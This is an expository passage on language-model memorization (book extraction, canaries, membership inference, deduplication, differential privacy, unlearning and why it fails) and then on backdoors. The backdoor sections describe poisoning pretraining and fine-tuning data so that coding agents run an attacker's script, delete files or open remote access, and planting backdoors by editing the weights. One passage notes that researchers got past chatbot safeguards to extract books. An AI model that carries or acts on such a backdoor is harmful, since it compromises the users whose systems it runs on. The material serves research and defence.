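| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three models were trained on *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of both books, but only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained them. An average across the collection would have hidden how much of these two books it had memorized. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the book.

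Language models can memorize a lot of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which offers nothing to generalize from, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, can store 675 megabytes, or the plain text of more than a thousand novels. Modern training sets are much larger, so a model can memorize only some of its training data. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized particular examples less once the data exceeded their capacity.

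Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these sometimes fail. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini and Grok continued the text on request, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, since most attempts across eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

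Some published figures for books are much less trustworthy. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models given extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, so the model could have rebuilt short phrases from names and events it had just read. (Cooper also worked on the two book studies above, which use stricter measures.)

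One of the paper's own comparisons supports the objection. A version of GPT-4o given extra training only on synthetic stories scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and the paper described such results as near zero. Some of that 19.4% may be real memorization, but the measure cannot separate it from coincidence. Running the same procedure on books published after the model's training would have shown how much coincidence contributes. The paper also found unbroken runs of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine memorization.

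### Planting a secret

A developer who controls the training data can avoid the problem of coincidence by planting canaries, which are made-up records that each contain a random secret. The developer picks a secret, say a four-digit code, inserts the record a chosen number of times, trains the model, and then ranks all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model finds them. Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a measure called exposure:

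$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Rank 1 gives the maximum exposure of 13.3, and rank 100 gives 6.6. If a model has learned nothing about the code, the code's rank is random and its exposure averages about 1.4. Exposure can therefore reveal partial memorization long before the model would output the code. Carlini and colleagues used the method to limit leaks from Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

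Canaries don't help someone who receives a finished model, and real secrets may not behave like planted ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested several kinds of canary while training a language model from scratch, and found that leakage depended on both the kind of canary and the number of repetitions. Carlini and colleagues had already found that two models trained differently memorized the same canary to very different degrees, despite having nearly the same accuracy.

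*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, bears on why models memorize. The most worrying results for canaries come from OpenAI, in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to rewrite emails that ended in a code. When the draft showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could hardly recall it later, even after many repetitions. When the draft hid the code, the model had to produce it from the surrounding details, and a few repetitions could be enough to memorize it.

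A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Codes that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure when the data also held codes that appeared up to 64 times, but exposure fell back to the baseline when every code appeared twice. So a developer who plants one kind of canary and finds no leak has learned little about secrets that occur in another form or alongside others. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and varying when it appears in training.

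### Guessing whether an example was in the training set

Membership inference has a more limited goal than extraction. It only tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. The simplest method guesses that it was if the model's loss on the example is low. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so stronger methods compare the model's loss with that of reference models on the same example.

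The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is the best-known test of whether a model was trained on an example $x$. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, records the loss on $x$ separately for models trained with and without it, and checks which group the suspect model's loss fits better. Suppose the losses average 2.0 with $x$ and 2.6 without, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A loss of 2.1 is then $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely if the suspect model was trained with $x$ as if it was trained without it.

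In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models to test whether an attack could tell which examples were in the training data of language models with up to a billion parameters. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models saw each example once and had about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, the ratio a standard rule recommends for using computing power well. A model with 140 million parameters and much less data than the rule recommends reached 0.753 after a single pass. Repetition also made members easier to identify. One model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the data.

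Correctly guessing that a text was in the training data does not mean that anyone can extract it from the model. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Many earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 with methods that used much less compute, but their benchmarks were faulty. WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so a method can do well by recognizing recent topics. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could separate the two groups. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such classifier, which only counted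 words, caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, far better than any published attack on that benchmark.

A random split can also go wrong if someone then deletes the non-members that overlap with the training data, because this changes only one group. On some such splits, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a model partway through training and using the examples it has already seen as members and those still to come as non-members. Since the training order was random, the groups differ in nothing else. Word counting and six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters then all scored about 0.5.

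*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts in the training data with texts outside it on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best two of 18 methods each reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. The more effective methods averaged 0.86 on purpose-built collections of math problems and 0.59 on everything else. The lower figure fits the near-chance results of Wang and colleagues on general text.

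Shi and colleagues then dropped the matching to see how a careless benchmark would affect the scores. Scores changed by up to 0.42, and some fell. On one collection of math web pages, the plain loss method gained 0.29 while the compression method lost 0.31, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a flawed benchmark.

Membership tests also become less reliable when few of the candidates are members. If a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, 91% of the examples it flags are members when half the candidates are, but only 9% when one candidate in a hundred is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a large drop of this kind for models that generalize well, and recommends using LiRA to rank examples by risk rather than to identify members with confidence.

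### Whether good models have to memorize

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some memorization is necessary for the best accuracy, because real data has a long tail of rare cases.

Suppose a tenth of all images belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each making up one image in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 images, each kind has a probability of about 0.37 of appearing exactly once. So about 1,840 kinds appear once, and together they account for 3.7% of new images. If a model can learn each of these kinds only from its single example, failing to fit those examples can lower its accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points. The model also cannot distinguish useful one-off examples from flukes or labeling mistakes, so the best policy is to fit them all, as long as most labels are right.

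Experiments give some support to the idea that memorization can help a model generalize. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that, on language tasks, removing the most memorized training examples hurt test accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that a model can combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases.

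But models memorize more than the argument justifies. *SoK* points out that networks memorize useless and mislabeled rare examples as well as helpful ones, and memorizing a random social security number doesn't help a model predict any future text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that standard measures against overfitting made it much harder to identify which examples were in the training set, without reducing accuracy. This is only limited evidence against Feldman, since overall accuracy could hide a loss on rare cases.

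How much a network memorizes also depends on its design. Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, takes each intermediate number, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained five kinds of image network with and without batch normalization, on data with some deliberately wrong labels. The networks with batch normalization learned more of the wrong labels, and did so faster. LiRA's AUC was also roughly 3 to 5 points higher on these networks.

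Doan and colleagues trace this to the size of the training steps. In a simplified model, batch normalization multiplies the progress that one step makes on fitting an outlier by roughly

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\left(1 - \frac{1+t^2}{B}\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $t$ is the outlier's distance from the mean in standard deviations. With $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $t = 5$ and $B = 256$, the factor is about 3.2. It tends to grow during training, because outliers that the network has yet to fit push $\gamma$ up, while ordinary examples largely determine $\sigma$. Penalizing a high $\gamma/\sigma$ removed most of the memorization of wrong labels in their tests and kept accuracy on the correctly labeled examples close to 100%. Wrong labels are the easy case, though, because a model loses nothing by forgetting them.

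## Reducing overfitting and memorization

Developers can reduce overfitting and memorization before, during or after training. Methods used before or during training have well-understood effects, but they require access to the training run. Someone with just the finished model has to correct it directly, and those corrections often do not last.

### Before training: more data and fewer copies

The simplest remedy is more data, and more varied data. As the training set grows, the peculiarities of any one example affect the average loss less. *Hubble* (2025) planted texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that models memorized the planted texts less when the training set was larger. But enough new data is hard to find. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the supply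 of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year.

Extra data helps only if it is new. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a standard collection of web text. Each copy trains the model to produce the same words again, and models trained on such collections copied over 1% of their unprompted output verbatim from the training data. With repeated passages and near-identical documents removed, models emitted memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so developers have little reason to skip deduplication. It also reduced the overlap between training and test data, which affected over 4% of the validation examples in standard datasets.

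Near-copies are harder to remove than exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model on the books. A membership test detected the sequences with an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in every copy but the first lowered the AUC only to 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a sequence planted once. Many deduplication tools look for repeated runs of 50 tokens, and replacing one token in each quarter of the sequence leaves no run that long. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences in The Pile, a common training set, have at least one such near-copy.

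This may be why deduplication sometimes helps less than expected. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found only slightly less extractable text in Pythia models trained on coarsely deduplicated data, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. Deduplication also doesn't protect a secret that appears only once, but it is still the right first step when the data is repetitive. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the number of exact and near-copies of a chatbot conversation predicted whether a model would memorize it better than the loss did, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.79.

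### During training: stopping early and discouraging odd solutions

Early stopping means checking the loss on validation data at intervals and keeping the model from the point where that loss was lowest. In this made-up run, a language model passes repeatedly over a small dataset:

| Passes over the data | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 3.55 | 3.80 |
| 8 | 3.05 | 3.70 |
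| 16 | 2.40 | 3.95 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.60 |

The training loss falls throughout, but the validation loss is lowest after 8 passes, so the developer keeps the model from that point. Its generalization gap is 0.65, compared with 0.05 after the first pass. Early stopping minimizes the error on new data rather than the gap, which would be zero for a model that had learned nothing.

The loss may fall again after it stops improving, so developers usually wait for several checks without improvement before they stop training. Early stopping saves computing power and requires only some validation data, though the final measurement still needs separate test data. Early stopping does not prevent memorization, as *The Secret Sharer* showed with the social security number planted in its training data.

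Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and the common weight decay setting $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. Examples of a pattern found throughout the data repeatedly increase the weights that encode it, while a single odd example can do so only once per pass through the data.

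The common weight decay setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, is far too weak when data is scarce. Kim and colleagues limited models to 200 million tokens of text and tuned the number of passes for each size. At the common setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for both was 3.2, which halves an unused weight in about 220 steps. With tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model on 100 million tokens and reached a validation loss of 3.88 with a tuned number of passes. Tuning weight decay and the learning rate together with the number of passes lowered the loss to 3.42, so stopping at the right time had not been enough.

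Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models helps further, because some of their errors cancel. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, three averaged models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Training and running three models takes three times as much compute as one, but a single small model trained to imitate eight such models kept 83% of the benefit.

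Strong weight decay can do harm when the model sees each example only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that it reduced a measure of overfitting from repeated data by about 70%, but raised the loss in single-pass training at every computing budget. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from it in one pass over 96 billion tokens, but a clear benefit in 96 passes over 1 billion.

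Dropout sets a random share of the network's intermediate numbers to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on one particular combination of them. It was introduced in 2012 with a share of one half and was standard for about a decade. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained language models in a single pass over the data with shares of 0%, 10% and 30%, and the models without dropout did best on every measure. They still used dropout when fine-tuning the models with several passes over a small dataset, where it makes sense.

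Data augmentation makes altered copies of training examples without changing the right answers. For example, training on randomly cropped photographs reduced overfitting in the Inception network. Text is harder to alter without changing the right answer. Xu and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens in a second copy of each passage and trained the model to predict the next token in both copies. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. It requires a second run through the network for every batch, so it is reasonable only for a developer who is short of text rather than computing power.

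### Limiting what one example can change

None of these methods guarantees that a particular record stays out of the model. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, though a statistical one. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

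With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, the example has no effect. With $\varepsilon = 2$, it can make any result at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$. An observer who starts with even odds that the example was in the training data can therefore become at most 88% sure that it was. The guarantee is much stronger against extraction. If models trained without a record would produce its nine random digits one time in a billion, models trained with it will do so at most about 7.5 times in a billion.

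At each training step, the standard method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds them up, and adds random noise. Shortening the gradients limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect. Large batches help because the same amount of noise distorts the summed gradient less.

In *VaultGemma* (2025), a team at Google describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained this way from the start, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The team tested around a million training passages, giving the model 50 tokens of each, and detected no memorization, not even approximate copies. But the model answered only 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2,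 and the team puts its overall usefulness at the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier. (Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.)

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens when text is repeated, because each copy counts as a separate example. Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. For seven copies, the standard bound allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so private training still needs deduplication. Using it only during fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Differential privacy is worth using mainly when the records are sensitive and the developer can accept a weaker model.

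### After training: filters, fine-tuning and unlearning

An output filter compares a model's output with a list of protected text and blocks matches. It takes little compute, leaves the model's abilities intact and is quick to deploy. But the operator has to keep a copy of the protected text, and the filter works only while the operator controls the system, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

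Further fine-tuning can also suppress memorized text. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) compared 17 methods and found that the three regularizers were slow and ineffective. The three fine-tuning methods worked but required too much computation, especially when the model had to stay accurate. The best of the eleven unlearning methods were faster and more effective.

The fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant often hides memorized text as a side effect. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced a lot of text from books and the assistant almost none, but most of the text returned after the researchers trained the assistant further on other books. As Cooper objected, their measure overstates the amounts because it counts short matches. But they used the same measure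 at each stage, so the drop and the return are probably real.

Machine unlearning aims for more than suppression. Its goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen a chosen set of examples, the forget set. Retraining without those examples achieves this by definition but is usually far too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

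where the second term preserves behavior on other data. In gradient ascent, the simplest version, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. The model becomes steadily worse at predicting the forget set, but nothing tells it when to stop, and its other abilities soon suffer.

Later methods weaken or stop the unlearning updates as they take effect. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) explains that negative preference optimization multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that shrinks toward zero as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The paper's own method stops once, at most positions, the original next token no longer dominates its most likely alternatives. If the original token's probability is at most 50% at 40 of 50 positions, the chance of reproducing the whole passage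 is at most $0.5^{40}$, about one in a trillion. This bound applies only to the current weights and may not hold if someone changes them.

### Unlearned material that came back

Users often shrink language models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and this can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. For methods that protected the model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

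Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds each weight to one of a limited set of permitted values. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that if unlearning moves a weight by less than half the distance between two permitted values, the old and new weights will often round to the same value. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that a typical update to a model with 8 billion parameters changes each weight by about $10^{-6}$, while the rounding intervals are about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$ wide. If weights lie evenly within the intervals, only about one in 840 ends up with a different rounded value, so the compressed model is almost the same as it would have been without unlearning. The harm varies, though, and in that paper's own tests, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose by only 6 or 7 points.

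Light fine-tuning can undo unlearning too, even with harmless data. *DurableUn* (2026) measured accuracy on forgotten material before and after a short round of training on unrelated public text:

| Unlearning method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 43.6% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 22.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| DurableUn | 4.0% | 0.0% |

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) also found that most unlearned models recovered the target knowledge after benign retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) show that text with similar sentence structure restored more of the knowledge than text about the same people, so a shared topic is not the main reason for the recovery. A company could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning in an ordinary update.

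Better tests of a model's answers would not show whether its weights still contain what it was trained to forget. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate an English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. When trained on Korean again, it still learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A newly initialized network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference must lie in what the old weights still contained.

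Researchers who design unlearning methods have replied with several repairs:

- **Larger or more concentrated changes.** Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the most relevant parts of the network, but the results depended heavily on the settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* puts the changes into a small set of weights and gives each change a minimum size, so that it survives rounding.
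- **More varied forget sets.** Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, which suppressed relearning and also reduced the damage to other abilities.
- **Repeating the correction.** McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, accept that fine-tuning weakens their method, and propose adding the same weight change again afterwards. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but cannot protect weights that others have downloaded.
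- **A partly new network.** Lee, Foote and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights with noise, then train it to recover its own earlier outputs. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

Other papers report partial successes. *KUDA* (2026) found that 8-bit or 4-bit quantization did not consistently restore forgotten knowledge, though 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that, among models that had forgotten equally well, fine-tuning recovered less from those that used its method. Most of this evidence comes from the methods' own developers, who knew which tests their methods had to pass. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) is a useful step toward independent checks. It applies the same quantization and relearning tests to ten unlearning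 methods for models that handle images and text, and does not use the results to tune the methods.

Keeping unwanted material out of the training data works better than trying to remove its effects later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to restore the missing knowledge, over ten times more than the best corrections applied after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text. Models with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, and only 150,000 when unlearning was added. When the researchers instead took a gradient ascent step on removed documents every 50 steps throughout pretraining, the models needed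 2.09 million tokens, with a modest loss of biology knowledge. That is still only about 0.01% of the text used for pretraining, so the method slows a determined person down but doesn't prevent them from restoring the knowledge.

Some of these remedies also affect backdoors. Deduplication can delete identical poisoned examples, though an attacker can vary them, and differential privacy limits the influence of each example, though an attacker can add more. Early stopping, weight decay and dropout probably do little, because the poisoned examples all follow the same rule. Unlearning and output filters can target an implanted behavior only if the developer already knows what to look for.

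## How backdoors get into a model and why they are easy to learn

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017) started much of the research on backdoors in neural networks. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. In its best-known example, a classifier for American street signs mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed limit signs. The backdoor still did damage after the researchers retrained the network for another task. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) places this early work in "model-supply-chain settings", where the danger comes from whoever supplied the model.

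Attackers can now also insert backdoors by putting text where developers will collect it for training, tampering with the smaller datasets used in later training stages, editing the finished weights, or altering the code that defines the network. For someone checking a model for backdoors, the main difference between these methods is how much access the attacker needs.

### Poisoned pretraining data

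Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so planting a backdoor through pretraining data requires the least access of any route. The open question was how many pages an attacker would need.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens, so a model that learned the rule would write gibberish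 after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 did not produce a working backdoor.

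Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had stated the requirement as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to insert more documents as models grew. If a fixed number is enough, the attack gets no harder, and a larger collection offers more places to insert them.

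Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second target behavior, switching from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. They guess that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

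*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this result is limited because the 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than a policy for stealing data, and because the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. The test was also easy because the prompts came from the same text collection as the openings of the poisoned documents, and because the researchers measured the backdoor before any of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

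Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned only this pretraining data. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The target behavior was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the model only has to memorize one short command to give the attacker lasting control.

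The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. With 0.1% poison and a company name in a file path as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A success rate of only 8% per attempt would be enough to reach that figure. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it is not directly comparable with an ordinary ASR. The poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of clean requests, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

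Larger models were more vulnerable. The same poison reached 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. All three models had the same amount of clean text, so the difference comes from size alone.

The form of the poison mattered even more. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model). Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The more effective form is also harder to filter out of training data, because prose is less conspicuous than a transcript.

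Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough for gibberish. With a rare string as the trigger, the final agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as many documents, it did so on 0.8%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance because they had trained only one model at each poisoning rate. The number of documents a backdoor needs, 250 in the case of gibberish, therefore depends on the behavior and on how the model is trained afterwards.

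### Poisoned fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and usually private, so an attacker has to work as a contractor, publish a dataset that others adopt, or fine-tune a model and distribute it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect. The security company AISLE's article *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a code model in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to implant a backdoor.

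An attacker can also insert a backdoor less directly, through preference data, the human judgments that reward models learn from. The attacker supplies some judgments that favor the harmful reply whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The reward model learns to score harmful replies highly when the trigger is present, and the chatbot trained on those scores learns to produce them. Rando and Tramèr used this method in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* to create a trigger word that works with any harmful request. The attack can fail at either stage, because both the reward model and the chatbot have to learn the backdoor.

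In November 2026, Microsoft researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In the same month, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well such an attack works. The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on records of solved coding tasks. In the poisoned records, the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a file, and the agent then called a tool with harmful arguments. The three target behaviors were deleting the user's files, leaking every command the user typed, and opening the computer to remote control.

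On tasks like those in the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 86% and 100% at the two poison rates the researchers studied most closely. On five public code repositories that the models had not seen, the backdoor never worked with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. It worked in 33–63% of trials with one for every four, and in 84–95% with one for every two. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore greatly overestimate the attack's success on unfamiliar repositories at the lower poison rates.

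The table compares these results with those from pretraining. The counts for Syros and colleagues are approximate, and the shares include the extra clean records they added to make the trigger more precise.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 13B | 250 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, 4B, rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Command on 1.4% of prompts (32 attempts) |
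| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, 4B, rare string | 500,000 | 0.1% | Command on 20.0% of prompts (32 attempts) |
| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning, 4B and 9B | 240 | 8% | No success in unfamiliar repositories |
| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning, 4B and 9B | 1,200 | 25% | 84–95% in unfamiliar repositories |

The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. To counter this, Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The backdoor had lowered the smaller model's score on a test of terminal work from 31.0% to 24.1%. The extra training raised it to 35.6%, above its original score, while ASR went from 94.8% to 96.2%. Their claim that this recovers "most or all" of the loss overstates the recovery of the larger model, whose score on a software engineering test fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, unless one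 excludes runs that exceeded the time limit.

The attack worked in unfamiliar repositories only when the poisoned records also taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. Without that, its success rate there fell to 1% or less. This was a weakness because anyone reading the reasoning during the attack would have seen the trigger mentioned, although few users read it that closely.

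### Editing the weights or the architecture

An attacker who can write to the file that holds the weights does not need any training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. The neurons lie in the last feed-forward block of a language model, a layer that takes a list of intermediate numbers $x$ and adds to it

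$$\sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\,d_j .$$

Each $j$ is one neuron. The weights $g_j$ and $u_j$ determine how strongly it responds to $x$, and $d_j$ determines which next tokens it makes more likely. SiLU is almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so $g_j$ works like a gate. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they contribute almost nothing on any normal input, and removing them barely changes the model's predictions.

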